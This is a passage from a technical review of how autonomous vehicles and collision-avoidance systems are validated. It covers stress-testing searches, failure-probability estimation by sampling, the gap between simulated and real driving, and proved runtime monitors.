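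|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the lane | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre of the lane | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs less than 1 per cent as many steps as tree search, after multiplying the tree-search counts by 100 to account for the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. In the second scene, however, the figure is 43 per cent even after that multiplication. Without it, deep learning needed 16 per cent as many steps as tree search in the first scene and 6 per cent in the third, but about 43 times as many in the second. The counts also measure different things, because steps are counted until the first collision for tree search and until the solution settles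 for deep learning.

The evidence on likelihood is more consistent, because deep learning found the likelier collision in all three scenes. Much of the gap between it and tree search comes from sensor errors. Every seed produces small random errors that tree search cannot remove, so their penalties accumulate over the run. Setting the errors to zero nearly closes the gap in the first scene. With two pedestrians, one seed also controls both of them, so tree search cannot improve one path without changing the other.

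The car was to blame for only one collision, which happened in the second scene. A pedestrian who keeps walking from that starting point is on course to be hit, which is why the reward is so close to zero. A conventional sweep over starting positions, with the pedestrian walking at constant speed, would probably have found the same fault.

### Repeated and unavoidable crashes

A search that has found one way to fail often keeps returning to it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, where two cars approach a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. They used AST to find 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to the car.

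Their remedy adds a reward for differing from the best failures already found. The method divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. Two paths that run 3 metres apart throughout therefore differ by 3. With the same number of iterations, the results changed as follows:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With a reward for difference |
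|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little and gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The search now found two kinds of failure that might reveal faults in the driving software, although the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Paths that look different can have the same cause, so a large distance between them does not guarantee a new fault.

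A second remedy counts a collision only if the car was at fault. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance and the proper response when the distance becomes too short. With no reaction time and braking at 0.7 times gravity, a car travelling at v metres per second needs

v² / (2 × 6.86)

metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, which is 9.1 metres at the crosswalk car's speed of 11.17. If a pedestrian is in the car's path and closer than that, the car must brake at least that hard. If a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the car has responded properly by keeping straight.

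Under the new reward, a collision counts only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. Corso and colleagues compared the two rewards by drawing 1,000 runs from each trained search. The car was blameless in most collisions found with the original reward, but in every collision found with the new one it had broken the rules at some point, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these runs, sensor errors prevented the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

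This result is partly built in, because the same rules define the reward and the measure of success. The verdicts also depend on the chosen braking rates and reaction time. A reaction time of half a second, for instance, would add more than 5 metres to the distance the car needs, and might change some collisions from blameless to blameworthy or the reverse. Corso and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and left combining them to later work.

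A crash can be the car's fault and still be implausible, for example if it requires three other drivers to behave bizarrely at once. AST discourages such crashes by rewarding likely disturbances. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a related approach that penalises simulated drivers who break traffic laws. That penalty has a drawback, since real drivers do break traffic laws and a self-driving car has to cope with them.

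### Splitting a scene into pairs

Each additional road user adds variables to the search. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reduced the problem by considering the tested car with one other car at a time.

The scene is a T-junction where the tested car turns left across traffic. Each car has 15 possible positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and two turn-signal states, which gives 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 states per car. Two cars have 810,000 combinations, and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. Four separate pairs have only 3.24 million in total.

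For each pair, dynamic programming works backwards from the collisions to estimate v(s), the probability of a collision from state s. The search then chooses each disturbance x with probability

p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. Suppose another driver holds speed with probability 0.9, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of a collision, or speeds up with probability 0.1, which leaves a 50 per cent chance. Then v(s) is 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059, and the search makes the driver speed up 85 per cent of the time. If every v were exact, all runs from a start where a collision is possible would end in one, and each collision would appear in proportion to its real likelihood.

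The estimates for pairs ignore how the other cars affect one another. A neural network therefore learns how much weight to give each pair in each state, and adds a correction of its own, using runs of the full scene. The share of runs that ended in a collision was:

| Method | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the disturbance model | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
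| Dynamic programming, with pairs combined for five cars | 16.7% | 22.2% |

With five cars, the new method produced collisions about 200 times as often as random draws. Making all disturbances equally likely also raised the collision rate, but the collisions it produced were far less likely to occur. In one failure from the new method, an approaching driver signals a turn but goes straight, and the tested car pulls out in front of them.

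The method still cannot find failures that require two drivers to act unusually in the same step. Four drivers with seven possible disturbances each have 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations per step, so Corso and colleagues let only one driver act unusually at a time, which leaves 28. The search can still make two drivers act unusually 0.18 seconds apart. The decomposition also works best when most crashes depend mainly on one other car. The three-aircraft failures of ACAS X, which arose from conflicting messages between pairs, would be harder to build up from separate pairs.

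### Models of other road users

Every likelihood in these searches comes from a crude model of how people behave. Koren and colleagues set the variance of their pedestrian's acceleration by hand, to 0.01 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Under that model, an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than none in the first direction, but only about 150 times less likely in the second. Different variances could change which collision counts as the most likely. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer also set their drivers' probabilities by hand and acknowledge that real driving data should determine them.

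The objection is weaker for plain falsification, because a collision in the simulator occurs whatever probability anyone assigns to it, and an engineer can look at the run and judge whether a person might behave that way. The objection is stronger when the search has to rank failures or leave out unlikely ones, because a wrong model may then cause a serious fault to be overlooked.

More realistic pedestrian models are becoming available. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. A pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the far pavement and up to 5 for progress towards it, and loses points for near misses with vehicles. Speed limits and a delay before each movement takes effect rule out some impossible manoeuvres. Unlike the pedestrian in Koren and colleagues' study, this one is trained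 to avoid the car. A search for likely failures would also need data on how often real pedestrians misjudge a gap or fail to look, which a reward for sensible crossing does not provide.

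## Estimating how often a self-driving vehicle fails

Regulators need to know how often a self-driving vehicle fails as well as how it can fail, but counting crashes on real roads is slow. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Researchers therefore estimate the failure probability, P_fail, in simulation.

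### How many random runs it takes

Suppose n independent Monte Carlo runs all pass. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on P_fail is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's measurements of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 Monte Carlo runs, whereas a simple car-following rule from academic research collided in 40 per cent of its runs. The upper bound on the truck's collision rate is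 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent, and it applies only to this scenario and this error model.

The 2,000 runs took about 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require 3 million runs without a collision, which would take one machine four and a half years. But the runs are independent, so 1,000 machines could finish them in under two days. This would cost about $47,000 at $1.20 per machine-hour, the rate Warner and colleagues use.

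Repeated tests do not count as independent runs. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect how the car drove, so they added almost no evidence.

Measuring P_fail takes more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

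and np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures. If P_fail is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, which for the truck would take about 150 years of machine time and cost about $1.6 million.

Neither formula contains the number of variables. Each run ends in a pass or a failure, however many disturbance values it has, so a series of runs behaves like tosses of a biased coin. Monte Carlo therefore needs the same number of runs for 5 disturbance values as for 600, whereas the number of runs in a grid grows exponentially. This makes random sampling suitable for large simulators, such as those in the Monte Carlo evaluation of ACAS X, although a more detailed simulator may take longer per run.

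### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws them from a distribution q that favours failures, instead of from the disturbance model p. The weight that corrects for this is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The estimate of P_fail is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs.

For example, suppose a run fails only if another driver brakes hard, which has probability 0.01, and the car's radar cuts out, which independently has probability 0.001. P_fail is then 0.00001, or one in 100,000. A tester who raises both probabilities to one half will see a failure in about a quarter of the runs. Each failing run has the weight

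(0.01/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.00004

If 250 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is 250 × 0.00004/1,000 = 0.00001, which is correct. Its relative standard error is about 5.5 per cent, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 33 million runs to reach the same precision.

Now suppose the car can also fail in a second, unrelated way, which has probability 0.00003 under p but only 0.00001 under the tester's q. The true P_fail is now 0.00004. There is a 99 per cent chance that the second kind of failure never appears in 1,000 runs, in which case the tester again reports 0.00001 with an error of about 5.5 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, it usually appears once, with a weight of 3, and the estimate jumps to about 0.003. The method is correct on average, but almost every tester gets an estimate that is a quarter of the true value and can't tell from the results that it is wrong.

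The number of variables matters again, because the weight of a run is a product over all its disturbance values. Suppose there are 600 independent, normally distributed values and q shifts the mean of each by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average squared weight is then e⁶, or about 400. A few runs with very large weights dominate any average, and 1,000 runs give only about as much information as two or three unweighted ones. With five values, the same shift loses the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the runs. A good q avoids most of this loss by changing only the disturbances that help cause a failure, but someone has to find those disturbances first.

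### An early large-scale test

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The car under test shared the road with five others, controlled by a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic. About 500 values were random, including the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of that network. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

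They found q with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of runs, shifts the distribution towards the most dangerous ones, and repeats. For the rarest event they tested, the estimates per million runs were as follows:

| Method | Runs for the estimate | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Monte Carlo | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

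O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as Monte Carlo. However, the 100,000 runs in the last row exclude the 500,000 used to find q (100 rounds of 5,000). Using all 600,000 for plain Monte Carlo would have given a standard error of about 4.5, half that of importance sampling. Importance sampling was therefore better only if the tester could find q in fewer runs or reuse it. In a second experiment, on a car that steered from camera images, finding q took 20,000 runs. With 50,000 further runs, the relative error for the rarest event was 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for 50,000 runs of Monte Carlo.

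### Sampling that depends on the situation

A fixed q changes the disturbance distribution in the same way at every step, even though a disturbance may be dangerous only in certain situations. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network that takes the current state of the simulation and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. A run's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the disturbance's likelihood under the original model divided by its likelihood under the network's distribution.

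The network first learns to imitate the original disturbance model. In each round, the algorithm draws new runs, tends to keep those that are both likely and close to failure, and adjusts the network to make similar runs more common. Every run also counts towards the final estimate, so the total includes the runs used for training.

The experiments covered four systems, with ten trials per method and 50,000 runs per trial. The estimates were compared with a reference value from 10 million Monte Carlo runs. The last three columns give the average size of the error relative to that value.

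| System | Reference P_fail | Disturbance values per run | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.0000196 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.0000590 | 500 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0000223 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.0000659 | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The new method was the most accurate on all four. Monte Carlo would need more than a million runs to match its accuracy on the crosswalk. The F-16 result is also encouraging because each run has 1,200 disturbance values, although the aircraft always starts from the same position. The smallest errors are near the limit of what this experiment can measure. Ten million runs of the pendulum contain only about 196 failures, so the reference value has a standard error of 7 per cent.

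The pendulum is also a real example of a missed failure region. It can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. The method's estimates were about 54 per cent too low on average but varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials. A tester without the reference value could easily have mistaken that consistency for accuracy. In the aircraft problem, the cross-entropy method sampled more intruders below the equipped aircraft than above it, whereas the state-dependent method sampled both equally.

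The state-dependent method has to read the simulator's state at each step, which was impossible with the compiled ACAS X software. It could also miss a failure region that none of its early runs approached. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* notes that confidence in an importance-sampling estimate is hard to quantify when simulations are limited, and proposes an estimator whose error bound holds for a finite number of runs.

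### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a nested series of more frequent ones (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, 2025). For a car, these could be passing within 5 metres of a pedestrian, then within 2 metres, and so on down to contact. If one run in ten at each level reaches the next, six levels give a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

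With 1,000 runs per level, the whole estimate takes 6,000 runs and has a relative error of 23 per cent at best. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 18 million runs for the same error. In practice, subset simulation has a larger error because it produces each level's runs by slightly changing runs that have already reached that level, so the runs resemble one another. It may also miss a failure that no near miss leads up to, such as a sensor fault that makes the car ignore a pedestrian.

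Companies already use this approach. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners said their testing included subset simulation and similar techniques, but named scenario spaces with many dimensions as a key limitation.

### Fitting a model of where the system fails

When each run is expensive and few inputs vary, testers can fit a statistical model to the results and compute P_fail from that. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses a Gaussian process, which predicts whether an untested input will fail and how uncertain the prediction is. Each round adds three runs:

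1. One where the model is most uncertain, with a preference for likely inputs.
2. One on the predicted boundary between passing and failing.
3. One drawn from the predicted failure region according to the disturbance model.

At the end, the method places a 500-by-500 grid of points over the inputs. For a deterministic system, it estimates P_fail as the share of the total probability at points where the model predicts failure. These predictions require no further simulation.

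On three artificial problems with two inputs and known answers, 999 runs gave errors of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. Spacing the same number of runs evenly on a grid gave errors of 58, 26 and 0.3 per cent, so the advantage over the grid depended strongly on the shape of the failure region.

The practical test was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from an aircraft coming in to land. The two inputs were the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and a failure meant the network did not detect the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 produced a failure, and the estimated P_fail was 0.0058. Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in 999 images, enough for only a rough estimate. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would have taken around 17,000 images, which is feasible in a simulator. The method's advantage over Monte Carlo is greater when runs are slower or failures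 rarer.

Unlike Monte Carlo, the grid-based method becomes much harder to use as inputs are added, because a grid with 500 points per input has 250,000 points for two inputs and about 10¹⁶ for six. The paper suggests other sampling schemes for larger problems but does not test them on the runway detector.

### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Engineers can also use data to measure only the part of a system that is hard to model, and verify the rest by proof. For a car, that part is usually perception, since no formula defines the set of real images. Engineers can measure how large the perception system's errors are in practice, then prove that the car is safe as long as the errors are no larger than that.

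Conformal prediction turns such measurements into a bound. Suppose an engineer records the largest perception error in each of 99 runs and sorts them from smallest to largest. If the next run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th recorded error. This holds for any distribution of errors. Reachability analysis then checks that errors up to the bound cannot lead the vehicle to an unsafe state.

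*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) improves on a single error bound by dividing the state space into regions and calculating a bound for each, because errors are larger in some places than in others. The method splits the permitted 5 per cent chance of exceeding a bound among the regions, so the total stays at 5 per cent however it is split.

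One of their two systems is Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The other is a one-tenth-scale racing car that measures its surroundings with a laser scanner while taking a corner. For each system, they generated 4,000 runs, using half to set the bounds and half to test them. They compared their results with an earlier method whose bounds depend on time instead of position:

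| System | Method | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | By position, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | By time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | By position, 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | By time | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

Smaller reachable sets make it easier to prove safety. On Mountain Car, the new method made the sets a fifth smaller but took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, but the new method raised the proven minimum distance from the walls by about a centimetre, to 20.95 centimetres. Much of the computing time was spent tracking many overlapping sets. Merging them more aggressively cut the time for the racing car from 213 hours to 109 without reducing the proven distance, but merging them further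 reduced that distance to 9 centimetres.

With probability at least 95 per cent, the racing car stays inside the computed sets, and therefore away from the walls, for a run of 50 steps, or about five seconds. The true chance of a crash may be far below 5 per cent, because a larger perception error than expected does not always cause one. But a 5 per cent chance of a crash at every corner would be unacceptable for a road vehicle, and a tighter guarantee requires more data. For a bound that fails at most once in a million runs, conformal prediction requires at least 999,999 recorded runs. With fewer, the required rank is beyond that of the largest recorded error, so the bound is infinite. The method therefore requires a similar amount of data to the 3/n rule.

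The guarantee also assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the starting positions, the kinds of perception error and the controller must stay the same. Geng and colleagues added blur that was absent from the Mountain Car network's training data, and the guarantee covers that blur because the recorded runs included it. It would not cover fog that appeared only after the measurements. If engineers retune the controller, the car may visit different positions and make different errors, so they must collect new data. The equations of motion must also be right, and those for the racing car assume that its tyres never slip.

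### What the disturbance model contributes

The standard error of an estimate measures only random sampling error. It excludes errors in the disturbance model, which can be much larger, especially in the tails of a distribution, where most failures occur.

The runway study's failure estimate depends largely on its model of the approach angle, a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under this model, about 3 in 100,000 approaches are steeper than 5 degrees. If the standard deviation were 0.7 degrees, the figure would be about 2 in 1,000, nearly 70 times as high. The failure probability of a detector that failed only on these steep approaches would rise by the same factor, with no change to the network or the simulator. The paper emphasises this dependence and recommends learning the model from flight records.

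O'Kelly and colleagues used records of normal traffic, which show how people drive around other people. As they acknowledge, these records don't show how people behave around self-driving cars, and drivers may well cut in more often once they learn that such cars always give way.

For the truck, Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors instead of measuring them. They chose errors meant to be at least as large as the safety requirements allow, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance to the other vehicle. They argue that a real sensor that meets the requirements should be at least as safe. This is reasonable, but the persistence of an error matters as well as its size, and their model scores the error at each step separately. Random errors of 2 metres largely cancel if the software averages over several measurements, whereas a constant error of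 1 metre does not. A sensor with smaller but persistent errors could therefore be more dangerous than the model suggests.

They also ran two guided methods on the truck. AST caused a collision in about 95 per cent of 300 runs. The other method repeatedly retrains a generative model on the sequences of errors that brought the vehicles closest together. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of these, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planning software. As with other guided searches, these collision rates do not estimate P_fail, so they do not conflict with the bound of 0.15 per cent from random runs.

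With importance sampling, a tester who changes p can recalculate the weights of the existing runs without rerunning the simulations. In the earlier example, if the radar cuts out with probability 0.003 instead of 0.001, every weight triples and so does the estimate. Repeating this for a range of plausible models shows how much the result depends on the choice of p, as long as q covers the failures that matter under each model.

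### Simulated and real driving

The simulator can also be inaccurate, and running more simulations does not correct this. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulated and real driving using a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. It tested a modular driving system, which used a laser-based sensor to detect obstacles and separate software to plan a path, and an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network turned camera images into driving commands.

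Besides full simulation and real driving, the researchers tried two combinations of them. In the first, the real car drove while its software received simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

| Driving system and track | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
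|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

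Simulation overestimated some failure rates and underestimated others. On the hard track, it missed the modular system's failures and made the end-to-end system look unsafe. In the unfamiliar room, it showed the end-to-end system driving perfectly, but the real car failed every time. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 about 8 per cent of the time, but one as uneven as 0 of 5 against 5 of 5 less than 1 per cent of the time.

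Lambertenghi and colleagues looked for the cause of the modular system's failures by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the fault was in how it perceived the obstacles. The simulation had not reproduced this fault because its sensor was too accurate. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, travelling 30 per cent too far for the same throttle command and turning left much too tightly. Even so, when the planner had the true positions, the simulated and real paths were only about 25 centimetres apart, probably because the controller kept correcting the car's course.

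Engineers in the industry report a similar pattern, even though a model car in a room differs greatly from a truck on a highway and commercial simulators are more detailed. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports their view that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. One engineer also noted that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware.

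Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. About three quarters of the studies tried to reduce the differences, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. A simulator with more realistic images or vehicle motion may still produce the wrong number of crashes. The reviewers argue that finding failures, comparing versions of a system and estimating risk need different kinds of evidence.

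Risk estimates are the hardest of these to support with real-world evidence. Engineers can often check a single simulated failure by recreating it on a test track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. To check a failure probability of one in a million directly, they would need millions of real runs, which simulation was meant to avoid. They can instead compare simulation with reality on quantities that are easier to observe, such as perception errors, braking distances and the frequency of near misses. For the runway detector, the researchers suggest flying some of the safe test points and comparing the network's output with its output in the simulator. Agreement makes an estimate more credible, but extrapolating from common events to rare crashes still depends on the model.

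## How proof, search and conventional simulation fit together

The six cases differ in both system and method, so their results are not directly comparable. The table summarises one analysis from each.

| System and method | Dimension | What was covered | Computing cost | Answer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa score table, by proof and exhaustive comparison | 7 quantities per table point | All 649 billion points, with every compliant pilot response | About 92,000 processor-hours for the 2016 comparison | Safe regions proved; 2.3% of points are counterexamples | One intruder, straight flight, perfect sensors |
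| ACAS Xa software, by guided search | Up to 300 disturbance values per run | 200,000 runs from 100 starts | Up to 70 hours on a laptop in the timed comparison | NMACs from 18 starts | Pilots obey after a fixed delay |
| ACAS Xu networks, by backward analysis | 5 or 6 numbers per encounter | Every route to an NMAC in a rounded system | Under a minute for most failures; 68 processor-hours for the proof | Real failures, and a proof for very fast aircraft only | Intruder flies straight, pilot obeys at once |
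| Steering networks, by bound propagation | 1 variable per road position | Every strength of fog, darkness or low sun at recorded positions | A few minutes on one GPU per case | 5 of 12 cases certified | Blended images resemble real conditions |
| Car at a crosswalk, by guided search | 600 or 1,200 disturbance values per run | About a million simulator steps per scene | Not comparable with the others | A collision in each of three scenes, one of them the car's fault | Hand-set model of pedestrians |
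| Commercial truck, by random sampling | Position errors at every step | 2,000 runs of one scenario | 26 machine-hours | No collisions, so a rate below 0.15% | Assumed sensor errors |

### Effects of the method and of the system

The truck study helps to separate the effect of the driving software from the effect of the test method. Under random sampling, a simple car-following rule often collided and the truck never did, so the difference came from the software. Under AST, most of the truck's runs ended in a collision because the test method had changed.

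The effort required depends on both the method and the system. The ACAS Xu analysis took little effort partly because nothing varied after an encounter began, and the ACAS Xa comparison was feasible because straight-line flight reduces to a short formula.

The effort a method takes can also limit what goes into the model. The ACAS Xa proof left out coordination between aircraft, so it could not reveal the fault that the search found with three aircraft. Koren and colleagues argue for approximate methods because simplifying a scenario until it can be analysed exhaustively may remove the complexity that causes rare failures. The three-aircraft fault supports their argument, although their own crosswalk study was itself simple, with one or two pedestrians on an otherwise empty road. A search can also run on an oversimplified model, and they call AST "not a silver bullet" partly because it needs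 accurate models of everyone in the scene.

Lee and colleagues argue that developers need to know which failures are likely, a reason that would apply even with unlimited computing power. These researchers are not opposed to proof, since Kochenderfer, who co-wrote both papers, also co-wrote several of the proofs about neural network controllers.

### Dividing the work

Conventional scenarios are the best way to check known requirements. An engineer can read one, agree with a regulator on what should happen, and run it on every new version. If the new version fails a scenario that the old one passed, the change caused the failure. Randomly chosen inputs are also worth running early, since they revealed violations of 15 of the 24 requirements in every attempt in the 2026 falsification competition.

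Guided search is better for finding failures nobody has thought of, especially those that require an unusual sequence of events, but its results need human review. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel stress-tested an earlier version of the navigation software for milliAmpere 2, a passenger ferry that made 400 public crossings in Trondheim in 2022. In most of the first failures, another vessel rammed the stationary ferry. The researchers redefined failure to require that the ferry be moving, then reviewed the most likely failures by hand.

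About 8 to 9 per cent of Vatle and colleagues' simulations ended in failure, and they say the results increase confidence in the ferry. The individual failures are more useful than the percentage, which gives little support for that claim because the search was steering the other vessels towards a collision.

Testers should fix the faults that the search found before they estimate the failure rate by random or importance sampling, because an estimate applies only to the version tested.

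Proof is most worthwhile for a component with few variables, an exact specification and a long life. The safe regions for ACAS X meet all three conditions, and they remain valid when developers replace the score table. Chip designers divide the work similarly, often proving smaller units correct and testing the whole design with randomised simulation.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a June 2024 workshop, describes a more formal way to choose methods. One group of participants scored systems from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including risk, uncertainty, the complexity of perception and how quickly a human would have to take over. They propose scoring verification techniques on the same scales and looking for one whose scores match the system's.

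The group acknowledges that the scores are subjective, and a matching profile does not show that a technique will work. For example, the report suggests that bounded model checking might suit complex perception. But a model checker needs a definition of correct perception, and nobody has a formula for the set of images that contain a pedestrian. Elsewhere, the report lists specifying perception as an open problem.

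### A ship, and a search that went out of date

Sitorus and colleagues tested a deliberately simple collision avoidance system for ships. When it detects a threat, it halves the throttle and turns right by a fixed angle. It responds to only one ship at a time, so two approaching ships can overwhelm it.

The search controlled two other ships. It could give each one up to five new waypoints, turning it by at most 30 degrees each time. The reward favoured courses that would intercept the tested ship and penalised abrupt turns. The reward did not use data on how often real ships behave this way, so the collision courses the method finds are smooth but not necessarily likely.

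The researchers trained a neural network with memory to choose the waypoints, because part of the simulator's state is hidden. Training took 5.4 days on average with 64 processor cores, or about 8,300 core-hours. In the first trial, the trained network caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. Networks from five separate training runs caused collisions in 64 to 69 of them. These were the same 100 situations used in training, so the result does not show how well the network would do in new traffic.

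They then changed the system to turn left instead of right. The same search now caused collisions in only 19 situations, largely because it had learned to exploit right turns. After further training on both versions, the search caused collisions in 55 situations with either one.

A trained search is therefore unreliable for comparing versions of a system unless testers retrain it for each one. A stored list of disturbances has a similar weakness, because a changed controller may steer away early and never reach the dangerous moment. Storing the starting situation as well, and running a new search from it, is safer. Lee and colleagues also suggest using their differential search to compare versions, with the old version as the baseline.

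### How the methods support one another

Searching for a counterexample before attempting a proof can save a lot of work. Suppose a proof attempt takes 100 hours, a search takes one, the property has a 30 per cent chance of being false, and the search catches 80 per cent of false properties. Searching first then avoids an average of 24 hours of futile proof work. Running random simulations in CORA before a proof attempt serves the same purpose.

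A search can begin in a simpler simulator that takes less compute. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first found failures in a simple simulator, then used each one as a demonstration for a search in a detailed simulator. Training began near the end of the demonstration, close to the failure, and the starting point then moved gradually backwards. This let the search adapt when the two simulators behaved differently. The method needed significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than a search that started there.

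Counterexamples from exhaustive analysis can become simulation tests. Jeannin and colleagues had billions of them for ACAS X, too many to inspect, so they proposed sorting them into categories and building test scenarios from the categories. Physical experiments can also correct the models. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project in which a robot hands table legs to a person. The researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical trials, using the results of each to improve the models or requirements of the others.

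### A small proved monitor beside a large unproved system

A runtime monitor checks a system's decisions during operation and can replace unsafe ones. The monitor can be much simpler than the system, which makes it a good candidate for proof.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways of adding their safe regions to ACAS X with its developers:

- Give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty when computing the score table.
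- Check the table's final advice in flight and replace it if it is outside the safe region.
- Add a penalty for unsafe advisories to the score corrections that ACAS X already makes in flight.

The check in flight provides the strongest guarantee. In the earlier example of two aircraft in level flight, a climb is safe if the intruder is less than about 347 feet above. If the intruder is 400 feet above and the table advises a climb, the monitor rejects it. By symmetry, a descent is safe unless the intruder is about 347 feet or more below, so the monitor can advise a descent instead. The check does not depend on how the table produced its advice.

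The monitor cannot help when no advisory is safe, and it relies on the same assumptions as the proof. ModelPlex, the method that Jeannin and colleagues cite for this design, also checks during operation whether the real system's behavior still matches the model. A monitor may intervene too often if it uses the first safety test, which the ACAS X developers found too strict.

A monitor can make failure rates easier to estimate. Let A stand for all the assumptions in a proof that a system is safe. Every failure must then involve a breach of A, so

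P_fail ≤ P(A is breached)

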